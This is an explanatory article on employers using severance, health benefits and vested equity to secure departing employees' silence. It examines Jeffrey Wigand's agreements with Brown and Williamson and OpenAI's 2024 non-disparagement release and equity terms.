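# Severance, health benefits and vested equity as leverage for silence, from Brown and Williamson to OpenAI

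## Exit payments and promises of silence

An exit agreement is a contract between an employer and a departing employee. It usually sets the last day of work and any payment that follows. In return, the employee gives something up, most often the right to sue over the job, and sometimes also the freedom to criticise the company or discuss what she learned there. Many American employers use these contracts, and most of them attract no attention. They become contentious when the employee knows something that outsiders have good reason to want to hear and can't easily do without the money that depends on her signature. The standard examples are the Brown and Williamson and OpenAI cases, which are three decades apart.

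The older case concerns Jeffrey Wigand, vice president of research at the American cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, which fired him in March 1993. As Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* recounts, the company sued him several months later for breach of contract and wanted to take away his medical benefits. He reluctantly settled and signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

The newer case concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, that the company's exit papers barred former employees from ever criticising it, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI was telling former staff that it had not cancelled any such shares and would not do so, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement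 Clauses* (2024).

### What a departing employee has coming to her

Joan Tully, a hypothetical engineer, has spent six years testing cells for a battery company and earns $120,000 a year. The company dismisses her halfway through a month, through no fault of hers.

Some of what Tully leaves with is hers whatever she does next. The company owes her $5,000 for the half-month she has worked and $3,000 for unused holiday. She also has shares. Employees of young technology companies often accept a lower starting salary in exchange for equity, which could be worth millions if the company succeeds, according to Business Insider. They earn this equity by staying for a required time. Tully was granted 5,000 shares, now worth $50 each, and has stayed long enough to earn 4,000 of them. Those 4,000 shares, worth $200,000, are her vested equity. The remaining 1,000 are unvested, and she loses them when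 she leaves.

A loss like this, which a contract imposes when a condition is not met, is called a forfeiture. Forfeiting unvested shares is routine, and Tully knew about it when she joined. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they do not trade on a stock exchange. Holders generally wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can sell their shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had cashed out at US$14 billion. A former employee may therefore hold valuable shares for years while depending on the company for the chance to sell them.

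Severance is pay or benefits that an employer provides after a job ends. Senior executives commonly negotiate it when they are hired, and Tully, whom the company has just dismissed, managed to do the same. Her contract entitles her to six months' salary, $60,000, if the company dismisses her without fault. It also entitles her to health cover for those six months, which costs the company $1,500 a month, or $9,000 in total. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so the health cover may matter more than the salary to someone with an illness in the family.

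Most employees have no such promise and first hear of severance when they are leaving. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, has published a guide for people in that position, *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. It includes a model letter in which the company offers a number of weeks' pay "in addition to" any unused holiday pay, and the employee gives up her legal claims in return. The pay must be extra because a contract needs consideration, something of value from each side, and paying people what they are already owed doesn't count. Suppose Tully's company offers her $20,000 on top of everything above if she signs.

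### What each promise forbids

The paper in front of her may contain up to three different promises, and people often run them together.

A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over past events. The EEOC's model covers every kind of claim the employee has "up to the date of this agreement", including claims under the discrimination laws. If Tully believes that the company chose her for dismissal because she is 58, the release is meant to stop her from suing over it, but by itself it does not stop her from telling her neighbours or a newspaper.

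A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, is a promise not to reveal information specified in the contract. That might be only the company's recipes and customer names, or it might be everything the employee learned at work.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to say things that make the company look bad. It can apply even when the criticism is true and the facts are already public.

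The table applies each promise to five things Tully might say to a reporter, assuming that the confidentiality agreement covers all unpublished technical information.

| Tully's sentence | Release of claims | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I tested batteries there for six years." | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| "The new cell has four per cent of this additive in it." | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
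| "Three of the forty cells we tested in March caught fire." | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| "The battery they recalled last year, which was in all the papers, was badly designed." | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| "They got rid of me because I'm 58." | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

The sentence about the fires is the one that buyers of the battery would most want to hear, and two of the promises catch it independently. Narrowing the confidentiality agreement so that it protected only the recipe would not free her to say it, because the non-disparagement clause would still apply. (Some statutes protect reports to government agencies whatever the contract says, which is why the table has her talking to a reporter.)

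Real contracts often combine these promises. The legal scholar Alan Garfield uses the term "contracts of silence" for any enforceable promise to keep quiet about something. His *Promises of Silence* (Garfield, 1998) reproduces the paragraph Wigand signed, which combined confidentiality and non-disparagement. It also quotes a clause from the insurer U.S. Healthcare's contracts with doctors, which barred them from any communication that "undermines or could undermine the confidence" of patients, employers or the public in the company. Read literally, the clause would cover a doctor who accurately explained to a patient how the insurer's payments rewarded the doctor. U.S. Healthcare dropped the provisions after a Harvard professor co-wrote an editorial in a medical journal attacking the practice.

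### Three ways to attach money to silence

Suppose Tully's company wants all three promises from her. Before it presents any agreement, she can count on $277,000: $8,000 in pay and holiday, $69,000 in severance and health cover, and $200,000 in vested shares. The company can try to get her signature in three ways.

The employer can offer *new money for silence*. If Tully signs, she gets the extra $20,000 and leaves with $297,000. If she refuses, she leaves with the $277,000 she already had. The EEOC's guide describes a real bargain with this structure, in which a worker laid off from a car assembly plant received $100,000 for giving up her legal claims, not for silence.

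The company can *withhold promised money*. It now offers nothing extra for signing. It stops the severance and health cover, perhaps alleging that she has broken an earlier undertaking, and says that both will resume when she signs. She has her $277,000 if she signs, but only $208,000 and a lawsuit to pay for if she refuses. Severance is easy to withhold because employers often pay it in instalments, so the company still holds most of the money for months. In another of the EEOC's examples, a company promised dismissed sales staff six months of severance benefits, then suspended the payments when they sued over age discrimination. A court held that the company could not suspend them. Wigand's dispute with Brown and Williamson is also an example of withholding promised money.

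The company can instead *put earned property at risk*. It tells Tully that it will cancel her 4,000 vested shares unless she signs. If she signs, she again has $277,000, and if she refuses, she has $77,000. If the contract says she also forfeits the shares for a later breach, she risks $200,000 every time she talks to a reporter for as long as she holds the shares. Under OpenAI's exit papers, as Piper described them, former employees could lose vested equity either by refusing to sign or by later breaching the agreement. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carries the opening of a later Vox report, calls the provision "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley".

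Offering a leaver new money and threatening to cancel her shares can give her the same incentive to sign, but the cost to the company is quite different. If the company had offered Tully $200,000 in new money, the financial difference between signing and refusing would have been the same as when her shares are at stake. A company that buys silence from 500 leavers at $20,000 each spends $10 million, so it has some reason to ask which of them know anything worth protecting. A company that gets 500 signatures by threatening to cancel shares spends nothing beyond what it already owed, so it can demand the broadest promise its lawyers can draft, from everybody, forever.

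A harder objection concerns the word "already". Suppose Tully's original contract had promised six months' salary *provided that she signs a release and a confidentiality agreement on leaving*. Then she never had an unconditional right to the $60,000, and a company that withheld it after she refused to sign would simply be following the contract. Shares can carry similar conditions, sometimes in documents the employee has barely looked at. Whether a company is withholding promised money or offering new money can therefore depend on wording the company drafted years before, and an employer who plans ahead can make one look much like the other. The distinction is still useful, but applying it requires reading the earlier paperwork, particularly to check whether it specified what the employee would have to sign.

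### What employers want, and what the public may lose

Companies have good reasons for wanting departing employees to keep quiet, and the clearest is to protect trade secrets. A trade secret, unlike a patent, gives its owner no exclusive right to the information, and Garfield points out that anyone who acquires it legitimately may use it. Yet the owner usually has to share it with employees so they can do their work. If Tully takes the additive to a competitor, the company may lose what it spent years developing, and a promise from her is one of the few protections available. Few people dispute this in principle, but companies apply the category too broadly. Moberly (2018), in *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*, cites the sandwich chain Jimmy John's, whose employment agreement for years treated menus as confidential information and barred minimum-wage staff from working at another sandwich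 shop for two years after they left.

Employers also want disputes to end. Dismissed people sometimes suspect discrimination, and a lawsuit is slow and expensive even for an employer who has done nothing wrong. The EEOC gives this as the reason many employers offer money for a release. Employees can benefit too, since they get a guaranteed sum now instead of an uncertain one later. But this reason for a release doesn't obviously extend to the other two promises, because a release can protect Tully's company from her age claim even if she remains free to talk about fires.

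A third worry is that a former insider with a grudge will attack the company unfairly. Insiders speak with authority, so a false story from one can do a good deal of damage before anyone corrects it. With a non-disparagement clause, the company doesn't have to prove in court that the story is false. The clause also protects goodwill, the customers' good opinion of the business, which Garfield counts as a real economic interest even where no trade secret or legal liability is involved. But the clause is poorly suited to preventing falsehoods, because defamation law already covers damaging false statements and the clause mostly adds control over true statements and opinions.

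Moberly further argues, on the companies' side, that once misconduct becomes public, positions harden and the company can find the underlying problem more difficult to fix than if the employee had raised it internally. This argument has some force where management is willing to listen. But Moberly also thinks that as the federal government did more to encourage whistleblowers after 2002, companies relied on broad confidentiality provisions to discourage them. Dworkin and Callahan's *Buying Silence* (1998) had described much the same trends in the preceding decade.

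But these contracts also affect people who never see them. Garfield asks whether a person should be able to commit to silence "as readily as one commits to selling cotton". A sale of cotton mostly affects the buyer and the seller, but when Tully sells her silence about the fires, the people most affected are those who will charge the battery next to their beds. They had no say in the $20,000 price, which reflects what her silence is worth to her and to the company. Garfield concludes that courts should police these contracts, even when people sign them voluntarily and are paid well.

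His examples suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Ronald Elwell worked for General Motors for 28 years as a safety engineer, and his duties included analysing cases in which the company's pickup trucks had caught fire in collisions. He left on bad terms, and he and GM sued each other. In the settlement he accepted a court order that barred him from testifying in cases about GM's products without the company's written consent. People suing over burned trucks then had to fight for the right to question him. Wigand did testify, and his case gives some idea of what would have been lost had he stayed silent. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his testimony for the states suing the tobacco industry the most important evidence to emerge from inside the industry.

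AI companies now face the same complaint. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024 a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive exit agreements to keep workers from voicing concerns about its technology. In November 2026 staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, objected to a non-disparagement clause that most London staff had signed when they were hired. One of them argued that disclosures by employees are often the only way the public learns of harms, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. Google says it does not hold former employees to the clause and already gives new hires different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

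## Withheld severance and health benefits at Brown and Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand joined Brown and Williamson in January 1989 after nearly twenty years in health care and biotechnology. The company, owned by the British conglomerate BAT Industries, was the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States. It gave him a research department with 243 staff and a budget of more than $30 million. *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner's (1996) profile for Vanity Fair, puts his pay at $300,000 a year, the most he had ever earned. Mike Wallace put it at more than $300,000 in salary and perks in 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the CBS report that carried Wigand's allegations.

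Wigand's pay affected what he said long before anyone asked him to sign an exit agreement. He had taken the job hoping to develop a less harmful cigarette. By his account, Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, told him to stop talking about the idea because it would expose every other product to lawsuits. Wigand told Wallace that he was angry but kept quiet ("bit my tongue") because he was well paid and a rash move would have put his family at risk. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called his account of these conversations absolutely false.

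The last quarrel was over coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco. In late 1992 Wigand read a report from the government's National Toxicology Program that described coumarin as a cause of cancer in laboratory animals. He says he wrote to Sandefur that he could not in good conscience keep using it. He also says the company kept it in because removing it would hurt sales. Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993. On 24 March the company fired Wigand and had him escorted from the building.

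Wigand recalls that the company gave poor communication and poor performance as its reasons. Its lawyer Gordon Smith later went further, saying that Wigand had been "less than truthful" and abusive to co-workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. The company's personnel records, which Wallace described on air, contained good appraisals for his first three years and bad ones for the fourth. This change is equally consistent with his behaviour getting worse and with his superiors tiring of his questions about health. Wigand admitted to Brenner that he had a problem with "saying what's on my mind", and she found that his manner had grated on colleagues, but he may still have been right about coumarin.

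### The first agreement

Wigand signed a confidentiality agreement that same month to receive his severance, according to *Anatomy of a Decision*, Frontline's chronology of the affair. The severance was continued pay and health cover for his family. Brenner reports that it ran until March 1995, two years after the dismissal. Two years of his old pay would have come to about $600,000, though the company may have agreed to pay him less.

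The health cover was probably harder to replace than the pay. Rachel, the elder of Wigand's two daughters with his wife Lucretia, had spina bifida and needed spinal surgery. Wallace said that one of the children required expensive daily care. In 1993, American insurers could generally refuse to pay for a new customer's existing condition, so a family that lost an employer's cover could not count on buying the same protection elsewhere.

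Wigand also left with a reference from the company's personnel director, who wrote that Wigand had shown "a high level of technical knowledge and expertise" and had been a major force in improving the research department. When Wallace read the letter aloud as evidence against the company's story, Smith replied that Wigand's lawyer had negotiated the text and that it was the only statement the company would ever make about him. If so, the letter is weak evidence about why the company fired him, but it does show that the two sides had bargained over what each would say about the other.

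The sources leave some doubt about whether the company owed Wigand severance before he signed. 60 Minutes says his contract provided the benefits, while Frontline says he signed to get them. Both could be true if his employment contract promised severance on condition that he sign an agreement when he left. By the summer of 1993 the question mattered little, because he had signed, the company had begun to pay, and on either account it had promised him the remaining instalments.

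### The suit and the suspension

For a few months the arrangement held. Wigand's wife recalled that he was optimistic, and he came close to getting a well-paid job through a headhunter in Chicago. He listed BAT's head of research and Brown and Williamson's previous chief executive as references. When no offer came, he began to worry, and he reportedly complained about his severance to a friend who still worked at the company. The friend repeated the remarks to Wigand's former boss.

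In September 1993 Brown and Williamson sued Wigand, claiming he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing the terms of his severance with an executive still at the company. The alleged disclosure revealed nothing about cigarettes to anyone outside the company.

Breach of contract is the better-supported account of the suit, though a PBS timeline describes it as a libel action over malicious remarks about the company's president. Garfield cites an April 1996 brief, filed by Wigand's side in a Kentucky court, that describes the later settlement as the end of a suit over a prior confidentiality agreement. Brenner and Frontline's profile of Wigand also describe a contract claim. Wigand may well have been rude about Sandefur in the same conversation, which would explain the discrepancy.

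The sources also disagree about whether the company stopped paying. Wallace said it cut off Wigand's "severance and those vital health benefits", and reinstated the health cover only after Wigand signed a new agreement. According to Frontline's chronology, the company suspended both in September and reinstated them in November. Brenner, however, writes that under the suit Wigand's medical benefits "would be taken from him". Frontline's profile says only that the company wanted to take them away, and the PBS timeline mentions a threat.

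The available evidence suggests that Brown and Williamson did stop Wigand's pay and health cover, for about two months. Wallace had interviewed both Wigand and his wife, who had lived through it, and two accounts say that the company reinstated the benefits, which it could only have done if they had stopped. The other versions are vaguer but don't contradict this, since a company that announces in a lawsuit that it will take benefits away may then do so. However, Frontline's chronology may follow the CBS report, in which case the two count as one source, which rests largely on the Wigands. A payroll record or a letter from the insurer would settle the matter.

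If the company was paying in equal instalments over two years, it still held about three-quarters of the money when it sued. It could stop paying without first persuading a judge that Wigand had broken his promise. He would have had to pay lawyers to get the money while he had no job, and even a complete victory might have come long after his daughter needed treatment. Lucretia Wigand told Wallace that the couple almost separated under the strain and went to counselling.

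The agreement Wigand signed in November 1993 covered everything he had learned in the job, which was much broader than the company's complaint justified. He had taken money for a promise to keep the terms of his exit private, so if he talked about them, even in a trivial conversation, he broke that promise. Employers also have an ordinary reason to keep severance secret, because the next executive to leave will ask for the same terms. But a promise not to mention his severance again would have dealt with the breach the company alleged.

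By then, according to Frontline, Brown and Williamson knew that the Justice Department had called Wigand, its former research chief, to testify in an investigation of its competitor Philip Morris. The investigation concerned a "fire safe" cigarette, less likely to set furniture alight, that Philip Morris had developed but not sold. Brown and Williamson could therefore expect federal lawyers to question Wigand under oath. That would explain the breadth of the new agreement better than a complaint about severance does, although the inference rests mainly on the timing.

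### What the new agreement covered

The settlement paragraph that Garfield reproduces required Wigand to keep secret "any and all information" he acquired "during and as a result of" his employment. This included trade secrets, privileged material and "any other information". Wigand agreed that all of it was confidential and belonged to the company.

Wigand's confidentiality agreement covered anything he had learned at work, whereas such agreements normally protect only secret information. Independent researchers in a government programme produced the toxicology report on coumarin, but Wigand had read it as head of research, so a literal reading of the agreement barred him from discussing it. The same reading would have barred him from giving anyone the laboratory's address.

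The confidentiality wording did not cover what Wigand learned after he left the company. He says that only then, from company papers that a paralegal named Merrell Williams had taken from a Louisville law firm, did he learn of studies on health-related questions that BAT had run in Switzerland in the 1970s.

The non-disparagement wording that follows filled the gap. Wigand agreed to make no statement that "could disparage the reputation and integrity" of the company, its employees or its products, or that would "otherwise reflect negatively" on the company or its products. Because of the word "could", the company would not have to show that anyone actually thought worse of it. The paragraph also does not exempt true or well-known facts. Read literally, it barred Wigand from repeating to a friend the health warning that a 1965 federal law required on the company's cigarette packs.

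Brown and Williamson would surely not have sued Wigand over a remark like that, but the choice was the company's, and he could not know in advance which remarks it would ignore. It had just sued him over a conversation about his own severance.

In the paragraph, Wigand also acknowledges a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like a trustee's, not to use the information against the company's interests. This gave the company grounds for a claim in addition to breach of contract, and it brought both claims when it sued him again in November 1995. *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand* (Simpson, 1996), a federal judge's ruling on which court should hear that case, lists four documents the company relied on: an employee agreement, a confidentiality agreement, a letter of agreement and the settlement. The company argued that all four barred Wigand from discussing anything he had learned through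 his job.

That position is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the settlement as much stricter than the earlier documents. If those documents were already so broad, the settlement's definition of confidential information added little, and any new restrictions must have been elsewhere, perhaps in the non-disparagement wording. Alternatively, the earlier promises may have been narrower than the company later claimed.

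The quoted paragraph has no end date and no exception for testimony or reports to public officials. Wallace and Brenner both describe the agreement as lifelong. Another part of the agreement may have dealt with testimony. According to the PBS timeline, a Kentucky judge said in November 1995 that the agreement barred Wigand from testifying without first cooperating with the industry's lawyers.

In return, Wigand got back money and health cover that the company had already promised him. The exchange was lopsided, whether or not the pressure on him legally amounted to duress, because his promise was for life and the company had only sixteen months of severance left to pay, from November 1993 to March 1995.

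### When Wigand spoke, and to whom

The table sets what Wigand did beside the state of the payments, using dates from Frontline, PBS and Brenner.

| Date | Severance | What Wigand did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | Suspended | Faced the suit over his remarks about severance |
| November 1993 | Restored | Signed the lifelong agreement |
| February to March 1994 | Continuing | Advised CBS on Philip Morris papers, but would not discuss Brown and Williamson |
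| April 1994 | Continuing | Testified that he knew of no fraud by the company |
| May 1994 | Continuing | Paid his first visit to the head of the Food and Drug Administration |
| March 1995 | Ended | Met a CBS producer to discuss going on camera |
| August 1995 | Ended | Gave CBS the interview about Brown and Williamson |

The CBS producer, Lowell Bergman of 60 Minutes, had received a crate of technical papers from inside Philip Morris and needed a chemist to explain them. He met Wigand at a Louisville hotel in February 1994. Bergman accepted from the start that Wigand's severance agreement barred him from discussing Brown and Williamson, and asked for help with the Philip Morris papers instead. CBS paid Wigand about $1,000 a day for the work, or about $12,000 in all.

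The settlement protected Brown and Williamson but not its competitors, so most of this work fell outside it. But after reading a few pages on fire experiments, Wigand exclaimed that Philip Morris was "way ahead of where we were", which told Bergman something about the state of Brown and Williamson's research. The settlement probably covered that remark, so on a strict reading Wigand had broken his lifelong promise within a few months of making it.

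Wigand otherwise kept telling Bergman that he could not discuss Brown and Williamson until his severance was complete, in March 1995. According to Brenner, he did not tell Bergman that he had also signed a confidentiality agreement. This suggests that the severance mattered more to him than the agreement, which was just as binding after the payments ended. In March, Bergman met the Wigands in Louisville, and Lucretia asked what they would do if the company sued. Wallace interviewed Wigand on 3 August, but CBS held the interview back for six months.

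The end of Wigand's severance in March 1995 explains his earlier silence better than his decision to talk that August. Other things had also changed by then. In January he had started teaching at a Louisville high school for about a tenth of his old pay, so the family had another income. In June his lawyer was negotiating with CBS over who would pay if someone sued for libel. On 1 July Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, put thousands of pages of the company's internal documents on the internet, and they supported much of what Wigand had to say. Even then he hesitated all summer. His wife was frightened, and he worried about losing the house if the company sued him for breach of contract. Anonymous callers had also threatened his daughters by telephone in April 1994.

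The agreement may also have affected what Wigand said under oath. In April 1994 a Justice Department lawyer came to Louisville to question him about cigarettes and fire. He testified that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, Brown and Williamson had never committed fraud. He later said that he had been worried about his agreement and had followed the legal department's advice to keep to the company's line. Only his word supports this, and he needed an explanation because the testimony contradicted his later account and his opponents used it against him. If he was telling the truth, the agreement did more harm than silence would have, because the government was falsely reassured by the witness best placed to correct it, and the company could use the transcript to attack his credibility.

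That same month Wigand watched on television as Sandefur and six other tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. He was furious, but he could not criticise Sandefur publicly, Brenner writes, "or his child might lose her medical insurance". Restoring the benefits was therefore more useful to the company than cancelling them for good. If it had cancelled them, Wigand would still have feared a lawsuit, but he would have had no health cover left to protect. Each month that the payments continued, he had a reason to keep quiet in public.

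In private, Wigand was already talking to the government. Investigators from Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering whether to regulate tobacco as a drug, contacted him in the spring of 1994. 60 Minutes reports that he notified Brown and Williamson before speaking to the investigators. But according to the PBS timeline, he visited David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, on 18 May under the code name "Research", which he would hardly have needed if he had told the company everything. Perhaps he gave notice of the first interviews but not the later ones.

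Wigand explained to the FDA how manufacturers used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine. He also seems to have helped the agency request particular documents from Brown and Williamson, which made it harder for the company to overwhelm the agency with paperwork. He did all this while still receiving severance. The payments delayed his disclosures to the public much more than his disclosures to regulators.

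Wigand thought the company had brought the trouble on itself. If it had left him alone, he told Brenner, "I probably would have gone away" and found a new job. This is believable for the summer of 1993, but much less so for the spring of 1994. Before the suit, he had offered the company's executives as references, which someone planning to expose a former employer would not usually do. But he was already angry about coumarin, and he would have seen Sandefur's testimony even if the company had not sued him. Frontline's profile says the executives' testimony convinced him to start talking to the FDA. He had also looked for an ally early on, using an intermediary in the government to approach Andrew McGuire, a campaigner for fire-safe products who later passed his name to Bergman. Wigand and McGuire first spoke in September 1993, the month of the suit.

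## Threatened loss of vested equity at OpenAI

Brown and Williamson stopped payments it had promised Wigand, while OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity. In 2024 OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary. Vox, whose reports that May made the exit papers public, said employees tended to assume that vested equity was already theirs, like salary they had been paid.

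### What staff held

A non-profit governed OpenAI's business, which capped the profits its investors could make. Instead of ordinary shares, staff received "profit participation units", each a claim on part of any future profits. They held these through Aestas Management Company, whose units corresponded to those of another company, Aestas LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for earning, keeping and selling the units. These rules are now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI has since reorganised. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a plan to turn the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation.

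Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a grant's units vested on its first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Suppose an engineer resigns thirty months after OpenAI granted him units now worth $3.2 million. The first quarter and 18 of the 36 monthly instalments have vested, which is 62.5 per cent of the grant, or $2 million. He loses the unvested $1.2 million by leaving.

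Pratt's $2 million is hard to turn into cash. He can't sell his units to a friend or an investment fund without the company's consent. He can't count on a share of the profits either, because the agreement opens with a warning that the company may never make any and may reinvest all its cash. His realistic hope is a tender offer. Under the agreement, the manager, OpenAI GP, decided when each offer would take place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part.

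By June 2024, OpenAI had held three tender rounds in three years, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. People who had joined a competitor sold separately, in direct deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved.

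OpenAI told staff it treated these groups differently because including former employees in the main round would delay the sale, and because the law required it to share sensitive information with everyone in the same offer. In earlier rounds, that information had included details of unfinished negotiations with Microsoft, which OpenAI would not want a competitor's employee to read. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. OpenAI loosened the rules later in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, but when Pratt leaves that spring, he depends on the company's goodwill to turn his units into money.

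### The holding company's terms

The Aestas agreement required departing members to sign a general release of claims within 60 days. Those who didn't sign lost all their units, including vested ones. The loss took effect from the day they left, so they also had to repay any profits the company had distributed to them since.

An employee who read this clause on joining could reasonably have expected to give up lawsuits and nothing else. But the clause also required a release whose "form and substance" the company found acceptable. It listed three kinds of rights that the company could not make departing employees give up, such as claims over things the company did after they left, but the freedom to criticise OpenAI was not among them.

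The company could therefore argue that it was free to put a ban on criticism in the release. Pratt could answer that he had agreed to sign a release of claims, and that a release with a lifelong ban attached is a different document. His reading seems better, since the company's would have let it demand almost anything, but he would have to risk $2 million to rely on it.

The agreement contained two other powers that worried former staff. One let the company cancel a member's vested equity if it removed the member on certain grounds. No longer working there was not in itself one of those grounds, so the power was narrower than Vox's description, which was that OpenAI could wipe out the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. But one ground was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and a company might well conclude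 that about a prominent critic. It is unclear whether this power extended to someone who had already left.

The company could also buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". Former staff told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to send the tax authorities a form valuing the grant at $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. The form is weak evidence that it could, because a claim on future profits may be worth nothing when granted and a great deal three years later. OpenAI said that it had never forced anyone to sell at $0. But a former employee forced to sell at a fair price could still miss a rise in the units' value soon afterwards.

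### The letter and the release

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for employees who resigned began with a two-page letter about final pay, expenses, laptops and key cards. Company health cover ended on the last day of the month in which they left. They could then continue it at their own expense, so unlike Wigand they had no continuing benefits for the company to suspend. Among these administrative details, one sentence required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those units.

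Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the letter, and Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, signed an acknowledgement for OpenAI GP. The letter did not mention criticism or secrecy, so a departing employee who read no further would have thought they were about to promise only not to sue.

The release itself had 25 numbered paragraphs and bore the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The first paragraph set out what the employee would get for signing, which was to "retain all equity Units" that had already vested. OpenAI offered no severance or other new money. (Whether a company can pay for a promise with something the employee has already earned is a question of contract law.)

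In the next several paragraphs, the employee gave up legal claims, as the title "General Release" suggests. The restrictions on speech came later. In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to communicate "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no exception for statements that were true or already public.

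This wording was slightly narrower than Wigand's, which covered any statement that "could" disparage the company. If Pratt complained about a former manager over dinner, he could argue that the remark was not calculated to harm anyone's reputation, but a newspaper article would be much harder to defend. The release preserved legally protected rights and permitted communication with government agencies, within limits.

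Under paragraph 12, Pratt would need written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any confidential information. The examples ranged from trade secrets and computer programs to staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". The release also kept in force the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Paragraph 10 made the terms of the release secret "now and forever". Pratt could discuss them with his lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but he would be liable if any of them told anyone else. Piper wrote, in a passage Willison reproduces, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence broke it. The published version forbids disclosing the terms but does not separately mention the agreement's existence. The difference is small in practice, because a person who explains that he can't criticise OpenAI has disclosed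 the most important term.

The secrecy also deprived later employees of a warning, because former staff who had signed could not tell someone considering a job at OpenAI what would happen to her units when she left.

If OpenAI established a breach, paragraph 11 entitled it to recover the units, its legal costs and "all damages" it might suffer. The essay *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that this liability had no upper limit and could exceed everything the person owned. To recover damages, however, OpenAI would have had to prove that a particular remark caused a particular loss, which is often difficult.

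The drafting was careless in places. Paragraph 11 refers to the employee's "non-competition" obligations under the release, but the release contains none, and two of the numbered paragraphs are blank. Somebody had probably adapted an older template without checking every line. But the paragraph about vested units fits OpenAI's own equity scheme and is unlikely to have come from a stock form.

### What company staff told leavers

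The Aestas agreement and the letter both gave a departing employee 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself became void unless it was signed within seven. In two cases that Vox reviewed, former employees given the seven-day deadline asked for more time to consider the papers. When one asked for another week, a company representative said the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When the other asked for two more weeks, a representative said that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was doing things "by the book".

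Neither answer explained how the two deadlines were related. If Pratt missed the seven-day deadline, that copy of the release would lapse, but he would still have more than seven weeks to deliver a release before the Aestas agreement cancelled his units. He could ask for a fresh copy, or have a lawyer draft a plain release of claims and send that instead. The warning about his equity was accurate if he never signed anything, but misleading as a reply to someone who only wanted time to find a lawyer.

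The release also asked him to confirm that he was signing without duress, that he had used a lawyer or chosen not to, and that he had not relied on any statement outside the written text. These confirmations would help OpenAI if he later complained about the emails.

Most departing employees gave in, according to Vox. After one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him in the next set of papers that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other chances to sell equity that OpenAI arranged. CNBC saw the same wording, along with a condition that sellers comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

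The new threat, to keep the man out of a sale, was easier to defend than the threat to cancel his units. OpenAI could cite the manager's power to choose who took part, whereas cancelling the units would have required it to defend its reading of "release of claims". If excluded, he would still own his units, but without a buyer he could only wait for profits that OpenAI had no obligation to distribute.

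OpenAI later told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they signed at departure. That could be true even if OpenAI had excluded people who refused to sign, because the threat was that they would not be eligible. But OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, and nobody has publicly identified a former employee whom it shut out for refusing. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

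### Pratt's three choices

The table sets out Pratt's position before OpenAI changed its policy in May 2024.

| Pratt's choice | His $2 million in vested units | Selling them | Criticising OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and keeps quiet | Keeps them | When OpenAI lets him | Forbidden for life, apart from legally protected speech |
| Refuses | Loses them after 60 days, or keeps them under the later threat | Impossible under either threat | Allowed, if he reveals nothing confidential |
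| Signs, then criticises | May have to return them, with damages and legal costs | OpenAI can leave him out | Breaks his promise |

If he signs and keeps quiet, he has units worth $2 million but no cash. If the limits from earlier rounds applied, he could sell all his units in one tender offer, after current staff had sold theirs. He would still be bound by his promise after the sale.

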